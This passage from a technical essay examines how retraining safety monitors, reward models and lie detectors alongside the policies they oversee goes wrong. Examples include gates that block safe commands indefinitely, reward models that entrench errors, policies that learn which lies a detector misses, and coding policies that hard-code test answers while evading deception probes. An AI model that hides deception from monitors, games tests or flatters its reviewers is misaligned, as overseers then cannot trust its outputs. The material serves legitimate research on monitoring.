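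More data on other actions may not help either. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) studies a learner that accepts cases whose predicted value is above a cutoff and sees outcomes only for those it accepts. In the paper's counterexample, one case in ten belongs to a type that shares no features with the rest. The true value of this type is above the cutoff by at most one standard error of the learner's first estimate. With a linear model, there is at least a 16% chance that this estimate falls below the cutoff. If it does, the learner rejects every later case of this type, and nothing it learns from the other cases can change the estimate. Its total loss then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

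Their solution is to accept a case if its estimate plus a margin for uncertainty is above the cutoff. The margin shrinks as outcomes come in, so a wrongly rejected kind of case gets enough trials to correct its estimate. Conservative Safety Critics does the opposite and raises the estimated risk of unfamiliar actions. Optimism lets the learner recover from wrong rejections, but somebody has to bear the harm from the trials, and I would not expect a developer to accept that for a command that might delete a production database.

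Learning theorists call the general problem *apple tasting*, because you have to bite an apple to find out whether it is good. Helmbold and colleagues made an early proposal that the learner accept at random some cases it would otherwise reject, less and less often over time. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) cites a later bound on the learner's regret that grows as √(dT log T), where T is the number of rounds and d measures how complex the possible rules are. Regret per round therefore falls towards zero, so permanent mistakes are avoidable even with one-sided feedback. The method in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) experiments only on kinds of case with few recorded outcomes, and caps the error rate among accepted cases of the well-observed kinds.

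### A gate that creates failures

Blocking can also add misleading failures to the log. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a shield that corrects a simulated robot arm's movements near obstacles. In one task, the robot had to pick up an onion without disturbing the bottles around it. Without the shield, it succeeded 81.3% of the time and caused almost no unwanted contact. With the shield, it succeeded 1.3% of the time, because the corrections that kept the gripper away from the bottles also kept it away from the onion.

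In 46 episodes of an easier task, each run with and without the shield, the shield rescued five failures and turned eight successes into failures. It therefore caused eight of the nine failures recorded while it was on. Anyone who trained a monitor on that log would be training it mostly on failures the shield caused, and could easily conclude that the policy needed more supervision.

Cui and colleagues instead let the policy act freely and recorded what the shield would have done. They used these records to train the policy, which then completed the onion task 82.7% of the time without a shield. Collecting data this way lets risky actions run, which is easy to accept in a simulator.

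### Self-confirming equilibrium

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a self-confirming equilibrium as one in which each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently. Because nobody does, players can repeat the game forever without seeing anything that contradicts their beliefs.

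An over-cautious gate fits this description closely. Blocking a command is the right decision given the belief that it is dangerous. The developer has correct beliefs about the commands that run, and is mistaken only about what would happen if the gate let the blocked command through.

A Nash equilibrium is generally more restrictive than a self-confirming equilibrium, and Levine and Fudenberg looked for conditions under which the two produce the same behaviour. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample to one of their theorems and proved a replacement with a different condition. In the case of a monitor, testing the belief requires somebody to do something that the current gate rules out, such as running the command in an isolated copy of the system.

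### The blind monitor

So far the labels have been correct or missing, but they can also share the monitor's errors. Suppose 10% of a policy's outputs contain harm that reviewers recognise, and another 2% contain harm they miss. Training removes the recognisable harm. The reviewers then label every output harmless, and the monitor predicts the same, so its loss is zero. But 2% of the outputs are still harmful, and this share can grow if the unrecognised harm earns reward.

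To the developer, this looks the same as a silent monitor watching a safe policy. A danger buffer would not help, because the reviewers never labelled any of the hidden harm as dangerous. Letting blocked actions run would not help either, because the reviewers would misjudge those outcomes too. Reward models can develop a related problem, called alignment collapse, when developers retrain them on their own policies' outputs. The next section covers this problem.

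The share of failures that labellers catch varies widely. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured it for three kinds of automatic checker. Public test cases for code flagged 82–91% of wrong answers, and constraint checks on logic puzzles flagged 35–56%. A language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems flagged only 9–13%, although the answers it flagged were nearly always wrong. If 30% of a policy's answers are wrong and the checker flags a tenth of those, the labelled failure rate is 3%. A monitor that predicts 3% is perfectly calibrated to the labels, but its prediction is a tenth of the true rate. The paper recommends trusting the flagged failures and treating everything else as unlabelled.

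A policy can also become harder to judge without training against the judge. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, simulated a robot arm that places a cube in a tray. A vision-language model judged whether the robot had succeeded from an image taken by a low front camera. Sometimes the robot failed by holding the cube above the tray floor without letting go. The gap under the cube was easy to see when the cube was above the tray's rim, but the rim could hide the gap when the cube was lower. In a separate test, the judge wrongly accepted none of 160 such failures when the cube was held above the rim and 148 of 160 when it was held below.

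The policy trained only on successes that the simulator had confirmed, so the judge's mistakes had no influence on it.

| | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended with the cube held above the floor | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of those failures that the judge accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted failures of this kind, as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

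The trained policy is clearly better, and far fewer failures get past the judge. But the judge now misses half of the remaining failures of this kind, up from a third, because more of them are below the rim. Some of the change came from how Guan and colleagues refitted the policy. When they refitted it to all its attempts, good and bad, the miss rate rose only to 41.4%.

The judge stayed fixed in this experiment, but if a developer retrained it on its own verdicts, it would learn that a cube held below the rim is a success. Correcting this takes evidence that does not depend on the same camera, such as a gripper sensor that could show the robot was still holding the cube. Guan and colleagues recommend keeping a set of test cases close to the boundary between success and failure, and reporting the share of failures missed alongside the total number.

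### Why a gate breaks the stable-signal theorem

Under Hardt's theorem, retraining settles on a multiple of the stable signal. This does not rule out the over-cautious monitor, because the theorem assumes *common support*, which means that every kind of case must keep appearing in the data, whichever monitor is in use.

The proof shows where this assumption comes in. Retraining chooses the predictions f(x) that minimise the average, over all kinds of case x, of

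w(x) × [E[(f(x) − outcome)²] + δf(x)²]

where w(x) is how common x is in the current data relative to a fixed reference population. If w(x) is positive, it makes no difference to the best f(x), because multiplying a function by a positive number does not move its minimum. The developer can therefore minimise the part in square brackets separately for each x, which gives the update rule from the previous section, (s + b × current prediction)/(1 + δ).

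With a gate, the training data contain outcomes only for commands that ran, so

w(x) = 0 whenever the current score for x is τ or higher

For a blocked command, the whole expression is then zero for any f(x), so every prediction fits the data equally well and the update rule no longer follows from the expression. SQRL's masking rule has this effect. In the "drunk spider" task, Srinivasan and colleagues found that the agent took the long way around the lava with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed between the pits with a threshold of 0.2. At 0.05, it would collect no new evidence about whether the crossing was safe.

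The score of a blocked command then depends on details of the training method. If the score doesn't change, the command remains blocked. If a penalty on large parameters lowers the score below τ, the gate allows the command again. This is harmless if the block was a false alarm, but if the command is dangerous, it can start a cycle like the threshold oscillation.

The fixed point is no longer unique either. Suppose there are m kinds of command with true risks below τ, and the monitor does not affect those risks. For each kind, the monitor is stable if it predicts the true risk and lets the command run, or if it predicts any risk at or above τ and blocks it. There are therefore 2ᵐ sets of safe commands that a stable monitor could block. With 20 kinds, that is more than a million sets, and only one of them leaves every safe command available. A monitor that blocks everything is also stable,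 because blocked commands produce no data that could show its predictions are wrong.

Letting each blocked command run with a small probability q restores common support. With unlimited data, any q above zero is enough. With q = 1%, however, the agent has to propose a blocked command about 1,000 times to produce ten outcomes, and if the command does harm 60% of the time, about six of those ten will be harmful. A training penalty usually makes actions rare instead of impossible, so common support may technically hold, but if the policy now takes the action once in a billion steps, there will be too few outcomes to learn from.

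### When the critic is too simple

Common support is not enough if the monitor cannot represent the true risks. It then has to fit some cases less accurately to fit others better, and the weights w(x) determine which cases it fits better.

In the earlier file-deletion example, deletions did harm 5% of the time if the agent had checked the files and 55% if it had not, and the monitor could not tell the two apart. Suppose people review deletions whenever the monitor's score is 0.2 or higher, and these reviews make the agent check the files 90% of the time instead of half the time. If the score starts at 0.1, there are no reviews and 30% of deletions do harm. The retrained monitor gives a score of 0.3, so reviews begin and the harm rate falls to 10%. The next monitor gives 0.1, so reviews stop and the harm rate returns to 30%.

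This cycle never ends, although every deletion runs, every label is correct, and the risk of each kind of deletion stays the same. If the monitor received a record of whether the agent had checked, it would predict 5% and 55% after one round of training, and further retraining would change nothing.

The same monitor could also have two stable scores. If the agent checked 90% of the time without reviews but only 50% of the time with them, because reviews took up so much time, then scores of 0.1 and 0.3 would both be accurate once in use. Which one the developer ended up with would depend on the first monitor.

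Hardt's version of the theorem for linear models makes the requirement explicit. The mix of cases enters the equation for the retrained model through a matrix that describes how the features vary together. This matrix appears on both sides and cancels if it is invertible and the expected outcome is a linear function of the features. A critic that lacks a relevant feature can violate the linearity condition. A gate that blocks every command with a particular feature makes the matrix non-invertible, so even a correctly specified linear critic cannot learn how much that feature matters.

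## What happened when reward models were retrained on the policies they trained

A *reward model* is a model trained to score the quality of a language model's answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the policy to write answers that score highly. The score enters training the same way as a monitor's training penalty, but with the opposite sign.

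As the policy improves, its answers stop resembling the ones the reward model learned from, so developers often collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. This process is called *iterated RLHF*. As with retraining a safety monitor, the judge learns from outputs that its own scores helped to shape. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, compares the resulting shift to the feedback loops that arise when analysts let earlier results decide which data they examine next.

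Unlike a gate, a reward model blocks nothing, so people can label any answer the policy writes. Experiments with reward models therefore show what retraining does when labels are plentiful, which is the easier case.

### Four rounds in AlpacaFarm

In 2025, researchers ran iterated RLHF in AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that replaces human feedback with simulated feedback. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward model had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons in place of people, and the researchers treated its scores as the true reward. In each of four rounds, they retrained the small reward model on new labels and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They tested the policy every 300 steps on 2,000 instructions it had not trained on, and usually ran the experiment with eight random seeds.

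They used KL divergence to measure how far the policy had moved from its starting point, in *nats*, the unit based on natural logarithms. In the first round, the true reward collapsed and turned negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats away. That is far enough that each token (word piece) in a 256-token answer, the longest allowed, would be about 2.2 times as likely, on average, as before training. Researchers call this failure *over-optimisation*, in which the policy keeps getting better at earning the score after it has started getting worse at the task.

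Retraining narrowed the gap between the small model's scores and the true reward from round to round, and by the fourth round the true reward stayed positive even far from the starting point. The gains began to level off after three rounds.

The averages looked better than the full distributions of scores, though. The researchers compared the two reward models' distributions because training pushes the policy towards the highest scores, so errors there matter most. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the policy had changed enough.

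The researchers tried several ways of using data from earlier rounds. Pooling all of it worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest round's data, or a sample from every round, still gave a large improvement over a single round. Ensuring that the sample covered every prompt added little. Because pooling enlarges the training set each round, the researchers also tried methods that need less compute, such as averaging the scores or the parameters of the reward models from different rounds. With the 70-million-parameter models, these did about as well as using the latest reward model alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores, or taking the lowest one, did almost as well as pooling by the fourth round.

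The policy's starting point mattered at least as much. The safest choice was to discard the trained policy after each round and start again from the original one. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original kept improving with the same method of sampling data. The researchers attribute this difference partly to lost *entropy*, meaning less variety in the policy's answers. A policy that always writes much the same answer rarely produces a better one for training to reinforce.

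A compromise was to start each round from a policy partway between the original and the latest. Results improved steadily on average, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover. Restarting from the original policy also has a drawback, because the policy has to relearn everything in each round.

### Why convergence is not assured

In an appendix, the same researchers describe their loop as performative prediction. The distribution map D(θ) takes a reward model, trains a policy against it, and returns the policy's answers.

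The contraction theorem would guarantee convergence to a performatively stable reward model if its conditions held. The researchers point out that the limit on sensitivity generally fails, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy. If two answers score 1.01 and 1.00, a policy trained hard enough will almost always write the first. If retraining the reward model swaps the scores, the policy will almost always write the second, although each score has moved by only 0.01. Penalising KL divergence makes this change smaller. A neural network may not meet the theorem's convexity condition either.

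The levelling off after three rounds might mean the reward models were approaching a stable point, but four rounds are too few to tell.

According to the appendix, a stable reward model would not be over-optimised, because it would still be the best fit to its own data. This is true of the fit, but it does not mean that the policy is good.

### An accurate reward model and a bad policy

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can entrench a reward model's errors. They define *alignment collapse* as a loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots to write poor answers that score highly, and the feedback on those answers reinforces the errors that caused the high scores.

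It is not obvious how correct feedback could reinforce an error. Gauthier and colleagues work out a case with a linear reward model, and a version with a single number shows the mechanism. Let y be the amount of detail in an answer, and let its true value be

10 × exp(−0.3 × (y − 3)²)

so that the best answers have y = 3 and are worth 10. The reward model can only multiply y by a slope w, and its score is wy. The policy pays a cost of 0.1y² for moving away from zero, which plays the part of a KL penalty, so its best choice is y = 5w. After each choice, the developer nudges w to bring the score closer to the true value.

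| Point in training | Detail y | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Best possible answers | 3 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Where it settles | 4.67 | 4.35 | 4.35 |

At y = 3 the policy is already writing the best possible answers, but the reward model scores them 1.8 instead of 10. Retraining can correct this only by raising the slope, which leads the policy to add more detail. The process stops at y = 4.67, where the score equals the true value of every answer the policy writes, so retraining no longer changes the reward model. The reward model would still score the best answers 2.8 instead of 10, but retraining doesn't correct this because the policy no longer writes them.

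With more features, Gauthier and colleagues prove that the policy also never leaves the direction set by the first reward model. If that model gave weight to an irrelevant feature, the policy always keeps that feature in the same proportion, because all of its outputs lie along one line and provide no information about other directions. The proof assumes that the policy finds its exact best response each time and that the reward model learns in small steps.

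### The parameter-steering term

Gauthier and colleagues trace collapse to something that ordinary training leaves out. Let ω be the policy's parameters and θ the reward model's. For a given reward model, the policy's objective is

J(ω, θ) = average score of the policy's answers − κ × KL divergence from the reference model

Let θ*(ω) be the reward model that results from retraining on the answers of policy ω. Ordinary training holds the reward model fixed while it adjusts ω. But a change in ω also changes the next reward model, so the policy's eventual result is F(ω) = J(ω, θ*(ω)). By the chain rule, its gradient has two parts:

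dF/dω = ∂J/∂ω + ∂J/∂θ × dθ*/dω

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient. The second is the *parameter-steering term*, which accounts for the policy's influence on the reward model that will later score it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (here, the policy) moves first and takes into account the response of a follower (the reward model).

To find dθ*/dω, note that retraining puts θ* at the minimum of the reward model's loss L, where the slope of L in θ is zero. The slope has to stay at zero as ω changes, so the direct effect of ω on it and the effect of the shift in θ* must cancel:

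H × dθ*/dω + ∂²L/∂θ∂ω = 0

H is the curvature of L in θ. If L is strongly convex, H has an inverse, and

dθ*/dω = −H⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂θ∂ω

The policy affects L only by making some answers more common and others rarer. The steering term therefore works like an addition to the reward for each answer y:

effective reward = score of y + g · I(y)

I(y) is the *influence* of the answer, the shift in θ* that would follow if y became slightly more common in the training data. The vector g is the gradient of the policy's average score with respect to θ. Their product measures how much training on y would raise the scores of the policy's answers in general. If the reward model minimises half the squared error, this is

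g · I(y) = (label − score) × (g · H⁻¹∇r(y))

where ∇r(y) is the gradient of the score of y with respect to θ. When the last factor is positive, answers that score above their label lose reward, because retraining on them would bring scores down. Answers that score below their label gain.

### Whether foresight corrects errors or exploits them

Gauthier and colleagues propose putting the missing term back, a method they call *foresighted policy optimisation*. They argue that it restores self-correction by keeping the policy where the reward model is reliable. Yet they observe that an answer earns a bonus if training on it would push the reward model to overrate it. They also describe sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model towards overestimates.

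Either statement can be true of the same formula, depending on the labels. If a reward model minimises squared error, adds an adjustable constant to every score, and has no penalty on its parameters, retraining moves the constant until the average score of the policy's answers equals their average label. A policy that maximises its average score after retraining is therefore maximising its average label. If the model is also linear in its features, the factor g · H⁻¹∇r(y) equals 1 for every answer, so the effective reward for each answer is its label.

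This works very well in the example about detail. Retraining on an answer makes its score equal its true value, so a foresighted policy maximises the true value minus the penalty for moving, and chooses y = 2.90. Its answers are worth 9.97 instead of 4.35.

Suppose an honest answer has a score, label and true value of 4.5, while a flattering one has a score of 4 and a true value of 2. Ordinary training favours the honest answer by half a point. If reviewers correctly label the flattering answer 2, foresight widens the gap to 2.5 points. If the flattery sways them and they label it 5, foresight favours the flattering answer instead. Ordinary retraining might eventually do the same, once the reward model had learned the reviewers' preference, but foresight rewards the flattery sooner.

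So foresight corrects the reward model where it disagrees with its labels, but it also exploits errors in the labels. The second effect is the dangerous one for a safety monitor whose reviewers can miss harm, because the policy would gain from behaviour that reviewers wrongly clear.

Correct labels are not always enough either. Most reward models learn from comparisons, which stay the same when a constant is added to every score, so retraining no longer ties the average score to the average label. The policy can then gain from shifts that raise its scores without making its answers win more often. When training uses comparisons or a penalty on the parameters, the exact steering term can even give a bonus to an overrated answer, if correcting that answer's score would raise enough of the other scores.

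### Foresighted policy optimisation in practice

Calculating the exact term would mean inverting H, which is impractical for a large network. Gauthier and colleagues therefore treat H as the identity matrix and count only the effect of each answer on its own score. For squared error, the result is

relaxed correction = (label − score) × ‖∇r(y)‖²

The last factor measures how strongly one training step on the answer would change the answer's own score. It is never negative, so this version always penalises overrated answers and never rewards one for its effect on other scores. This version does not correct for bad labels, and it needs a label for every answer the policy considers. A developer who had those labels could train the policy on them directly.

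The first test of the relaxed correction was a simulation in which each output was a list of ten numbers and the true value peaked at 10. The reward model, a small neural network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the latest 50 outputs. Over 4,000 rounds of 15 policy updates each, the policy under ordinary training approached the best output and then drifted away from it. With the correction, which had access to the true values, the policy converged to the best output.

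The current version of the paper, from November 2026, adds two tests that make the collapse look less fundamental. Widening both layers to 256 units, which gives the reward model nearly 50 times as many parameters, largely removed the collapse under ordinary training. So did letting the reward model keep training on every past output, but enlarging the buffer from 1 output to 500 did not reliably help. The original version, from May, called collapse inevitable when training leaves out the steering term, but in these tests ordinary training came close to the best output without it.

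The derivation also needs strong convexity. Gauthier and colleagues checked for it at 81 points during training, and it failed at all of them because the loss curved downwards in at least one direction. Even so, the update from the relaxed correction pointed in nearly the same direction as the one calculated with H⁻¹, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical directions.

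The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short answers, and training reinforced the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. The reward model then learned from a comparison between that answer and one from a frozen copy of the original Llama model.

Besides the relaxed correction, they tested a *lookahead* version that does not need labels for the candidate answers. It uses the reward model's latest update to estimate whether the model overrates an answer. If the update reduced the model's preference for the answer over the reference answer, the model had probably overrated it. In 92.7% of cases, this estimate had the same sign as the error calculated from the labels.

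Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Compared with ordinary training | Won | Lost | Tied | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed correction | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first result is clear, and the relaxed version also won in the May version of the paper, by 56.6%, with a different model as the judge. But the relaxed version had an advantage because it used the labels when choosing among the eight answers, which ordinary training did not. The lookahead version is a fairer test, but its lead is small. Two equally good policies would show a gap this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. An earlier label-free version, which penalised every answer with a strong effect on the reward model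 whether or not it was overrated, won 140 comparisons and lost 135. In the current version of the paper, all three policies scored about the same on general-knowledge tests.

The labels are a bigger concern. They came from the frozen copy of Llama, which rated each answer by the probability it assigned to the text, so an answer's "true value" was in effect its likelihood under the model that the policy started from. Correcting towards this value pulls the policy back towards its starting point, much as a KL penalty would, and this alone might explain some of the gain in truthfulness. The experiment compared the trained policies only with one another and not with the original model, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from this pull, or whether ordinary training made the answers worse over time.

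### Why one loop improved and the other collapsed

In AlpacaFarm, retraining the reward model reduced over-optimisation. In the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, a policy got worse while its reward model was retrained thousands of times. The two results are compatible because the training loops differed in almost every important respect.

| | AlpacaFarm, best runs | Simulated outputs | Llama-3.2-1B |
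|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Fixed 7B reward model | Exact true value | Likelihood under the original model |
| Data for retraining | All rounds | Latest 50 outputs | Latest four comparisons |
| Policy at each round | Restarts | Continues | Continues |
| Trainable part of the reward model | Whole 70M or 160M network | Small network | Final layer only |
| Updates or rounds of retraining | 4 | 4,000 | 125 |

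The AlpacaFarm reward models went out of date because each one stayed fixed for 6,000 steps while the policy moved away from the reward model's training data. New labels repaired much of the damage. The reward model in the simulation was always up to date, but it was trained on only 50 examples. With five new outputs per round, these covered only the last ten rounds, and the model had too few parameters to fit the whole range of outputs anyway. More frequent retraining would help with outdated reward models like AlpacaFarm's, but not with the limits of the one in the simulation.

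Pooling helped in both experiments because old examples keep the reward model from forgetting earlier data, including good answers that the policy no longer writes. The same should hold for monitors. Pooling also makes successive reward models more alike, since after four equal rounds the newest data are only a quarter of the total. Keeping old data made correction very slow in Hardt's calculation, but there the old labels came from an earlier model that later models were meant to improve on. The AlpacaFarm labels all came from the same fixed source, so old labels were as good as new ones.

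The evidence on restarting the policy is more mixed. In AlpacaFarm, restarting worked even when the reward model used only the latest data, while a policy that continued training failed to recover even when the reward model used data sampled from every round. In the simulation, a policy that continued training did well once the reward model kept all its past data. The results may differ because a policy that outputs ten numbers can always move back a little at a time, whereas a language model that has lost its variety may no longer write the answers it would need to learn from. A developer who retrains a monitor alongside a language model would be wise to keep an early copy of the policy.

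Larger reward models did better in both experiments. But the largest in AlpacaFarm had only 160 million parameters, and the larger network in the simulation had about 69,000, so neither experiment shows whether a larger reward model stays ahead of a policy that is also growing.

Showing a reward model more of the policy's behaviour does not help much without new labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested this in simulated counselling sessions, where the policy wrote up to four replies and the reward model scored each one after seeing the conversation so far. The reward model could therefore have penalised habits the policy repeated, but it remained easy to game, and the policy fell into the same patterns as in single replies.

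None of these experiments used human labels, and in none of them could the policy change the labeller's standards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other without an outside reference can settle on shared shortcuts. Pooling and restarting would not prevent this. If reviewers made the same mistake in every round, pooling would give the reward model four rounds of consistent evidence for it, and each restarted policy would learn it again.

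## What happened when lie detectors and reasoning monitors met training

A lie detector or a reasoning monitor looks for one kind of misconduct, unlike a reward model, which scores the overall quality of an answer. Training can weaken such a monitor through pressure or drift. *Pressure* occurs when outputs with lower risk scores earn more reward, so that training favours whatever the monitor misses. *Drift* is change that would have happened without the monitor, because learning a task alters a policy's text and activations. The clearest way to tell them apart is to run the same training with and without the monitor in the reward.

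### A lie detector that helps to label the data

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one conversation, an app's log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the earlier context, so the experiment leaves out subtler forms of deception.

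In the experiment, a developer has two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers are fooled by lies and prefer them to the truth, while expensive reviewers recognise the lies. The developer has expensive reviewers label 5% of the data and trains a lie detector on their labels. The detector is a probe on the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For the remaining data, expensive reviewers label any answer the detector flags, and cheap reviewers label the rest.

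Cundy and Gleave simulated all the reviewers, using fixed rewards of 1 for a truthful answer, 2 for an undetected lie and −1 for a detected lie. The simulated reviewers chose between answers at random, with probabilities based on these rewards, and chose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time. By the paper's formula, they chose a detected lie over the truth 12% of the time, although the paper gives the figure as 5%.

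They then trained policies on these choices in two ways. The on-policy method, GRPO, first fits a reward model to the choices. The policy then writes eight answers to each prompt, and training reinforces the ones the reward model scores highest. The off-policy method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the stored pairs, without having it write any answers during training.

The detector affected only the labels, and Cundy and Gleave did not refit it or the reward model as the policy changed. For their main results, they also ran the detector on the original model's activations rather than the trained policy's. Drift in the policy's own activations therefore could not affect the detector's scores, which could change only through what the policy wrote.

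### When lying should pay

Suppose the detector catches every lie with the same probability t. A lie then earns, on average,

t × (−1) + (1 − t) × 2 = 2 − 3t

Telling the truth gets a reward of 1, so lying gets a higher reward only if 2 − 3t is greater than 1, meaning t is below one third. For every policy in the table below, the detector's t was well above one third.

| Training method | Share of lies detected during labelling | Average reward for a lie in the dataset | Deceptive answers after training |
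|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

The first policy lied almost all the time, even though lying earned much less reward on average than telling the truth. More generally, GRPO produced deception rates above 85% once the detection rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%. DPO kept deception under 25% at realistic detection rates, but the original Llama model gave deceptive answers to 22% of the questions, so a result just under 25% is no improvement.

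The one-third threshold fails because t is an average over the lies in the dataset, and a trained policy does not have to lie in the same proportions. Suppose there are several kinds of lie, the detector catches kind k with probability tₖ, and a fraction qₖ of the policy's lies are of that kind. The detection rate that the policy faces is

t(π) = q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + …

Training changes the fractions qₖ. If the detector always catches 70% of the lies in the dataset and never catches the other 30%, its average detection rate is 70% and a lie earns −0.1 on average. A policy that tells only the lies the detector never catches earns 2 every time. Lying can therefore earn more than honesty whenever the policy can find any kind of lie with a detection rate below one third, however high the average rate is. The same selection raised the harm rate in the earlier file-deletion example.

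Random checks don't have this weakness. If expensive reviewers examined a random 40% of all answers and recognised every lie they read, the detection rate would be 40% for every kind of lie. The policy could not lower that rate, so the threshold would hold exactly. Cundy and Gleave compared the two approaches using the same number of expensive reviews. Their method needs 54,600 reviews for 120,000 answers, including those used to fit the detector, when the detector catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of truthful answers. The same number of random reviews would cover 45.5% of the answers, and the average reward for a lie would be 0.64. (The paper gives −0.29, which does not follow from its formula, but both figures are below 1.) Half of the answers in their setup are lies. They expect the detector to have a clear advantage when lies are rarer, because random checks would then spend most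 of the reviewers' time on honest answers.

### Why a better detector or a stronger KL penalty kept policies honest

Selection alone does not explain the results. The policy trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied only 8% of the time. If selection were the only cause, that detector would have failed too, because the one lie in twenty it missed would still earn a reward of 2.

The policy trains against a reward model rather than the detector itself, and the reward model has to learn from examples which lies go undetected. A detector that catches 57% of 60,000 lies leaves about 26,000 such examples, while one that catches 95% leaves 3,000. Cundy and Gleave tested this explanation with a stronger reward model that learned from the exact rewards instead of noisy choices. In this comparison, policies became honest at detection rates above about 60% with the ordinary reward model,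 but only above about 75% with the stronger one.

As the detector improved, the stronger reward model also identified a smaller share of the lies the detector missed. That share was about 55% at a detection rate of 70% and about 35% at 88%. Deception fell much more steeply, from about 90% to about 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's accuracy alone can explain so large a drop.

The KL penalty was the other deciding factor. Let κ be its coefficient, and suppose training finds the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, so training multiplies the odds of an undetected lie relative to the truth by e^(1/κ). That is a factor of 2.7 if κ is 1, but about 22,000 if κ is 0.1, the default in these experiments. With perfect optimisation, the default penalty would not have kept the policy honest even at a 95% detection rate. The penalty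 was enough in practice because the reward model could not reliably identify the undetected lies.

The penalty mattered most with a mediocre detector. At a detection rate of about 70%, roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies when κ was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as κ increased. At a detection rate of about 90%, κ made much less difference. Raising the detection rate from 68% to 91% required raising the intended false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, which a developer could probably accept.

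DPO's honesty seems to come from learning less about the detector. At a detection rate of 82%, a policy that lied as often as the labels favoured lies would lie 17% to 23% of the time, depending on whether one uses the paper's figure for detected lies or the one from its formula. The DPO policy lied 15% of the time. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO learns roughly how often reviewers prefer lies, but not which lies the detector misses. On-policy methods usually produce better models, so a developer who chose DPO for its honesty might give up some quality. The experiment could not measure that loss because its dataset has no score for how helpful an answer is.

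A variant of the procedure drops the expensive reviewers after the detector is fitted and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, even if it is truthful. In an example with 60,000 lies, an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, this saves 48,600 reviews. Preliminary results resembled the original ones at detection rates between 50% and 90%. Above 90%, deception increased again, and one policy trained at 95% was markedly more deceptive. Reaching such high detection rates requires flagging many truthful answers, and Cundy and Gleave suspect that these false alarms gave the reward model extra information about the detector.

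The lie-detector paper recommends detection rates above 90%, off-policy training, a strong KL penalty and a separate monitor that plays no part in the labelling. These results may not generalise, because they come from one dataset with simulated reviewers, and models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size. Detectors improve with scale, from an AUROC of 0.981 on the smallest model to 0.995 on one with 70 billion parameters. But larger reward models will probably need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses, and developers of reasoning models now use a very small KL penalty (κ).

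In the terms of performative prediction, detectors with different thresholds are different monitors θ, and the policies trained against them show the resulting D(θ). Around a detection rate of 70%, a modest change in the threshold moved GRPO policies from mostly honest to mostly deceptive. The experiment covers only one round, since nobody refitted the detector on the deceptive policy's answers. A refitted detector might well have caught them. Many of those answers scored below the training threshold but still well above truthful answers, so a stricter threshold alone would have caught some, though with more false alarms.

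### Drift and pressure in The Obfuscation Atlas

Cundy and Gleave designed their setup to reward undetected lies. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) uses a coding environment where deception can arise from an ordinary flaw in the reward. The policy earns reward when its program passes a set of tests, which it can do by hard-coding the expected results instead of solving the problem. During training, the reward also includes a penalty based on a deception probe's score.

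The paper distinguishes three outcomes. The policy may remain honest. It may become deceptive while its internal representations change so much that the probe no longer detects deception, which the paper calls *obfuscated activations*. Or it may produce deceptive outputs that the probe scores as honest, which the paper calls an *obfuscated policy*.

Obfuscated activations appeared with or without the detector penalty, so they were a product of drift. Reinforcement learning on the coding task was enough to make the probe unreliable. The penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies. This matches how policy-gradient training works. The update for an output y is proportional to

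(task reward − λ × risk score) × ∇ log π(y)

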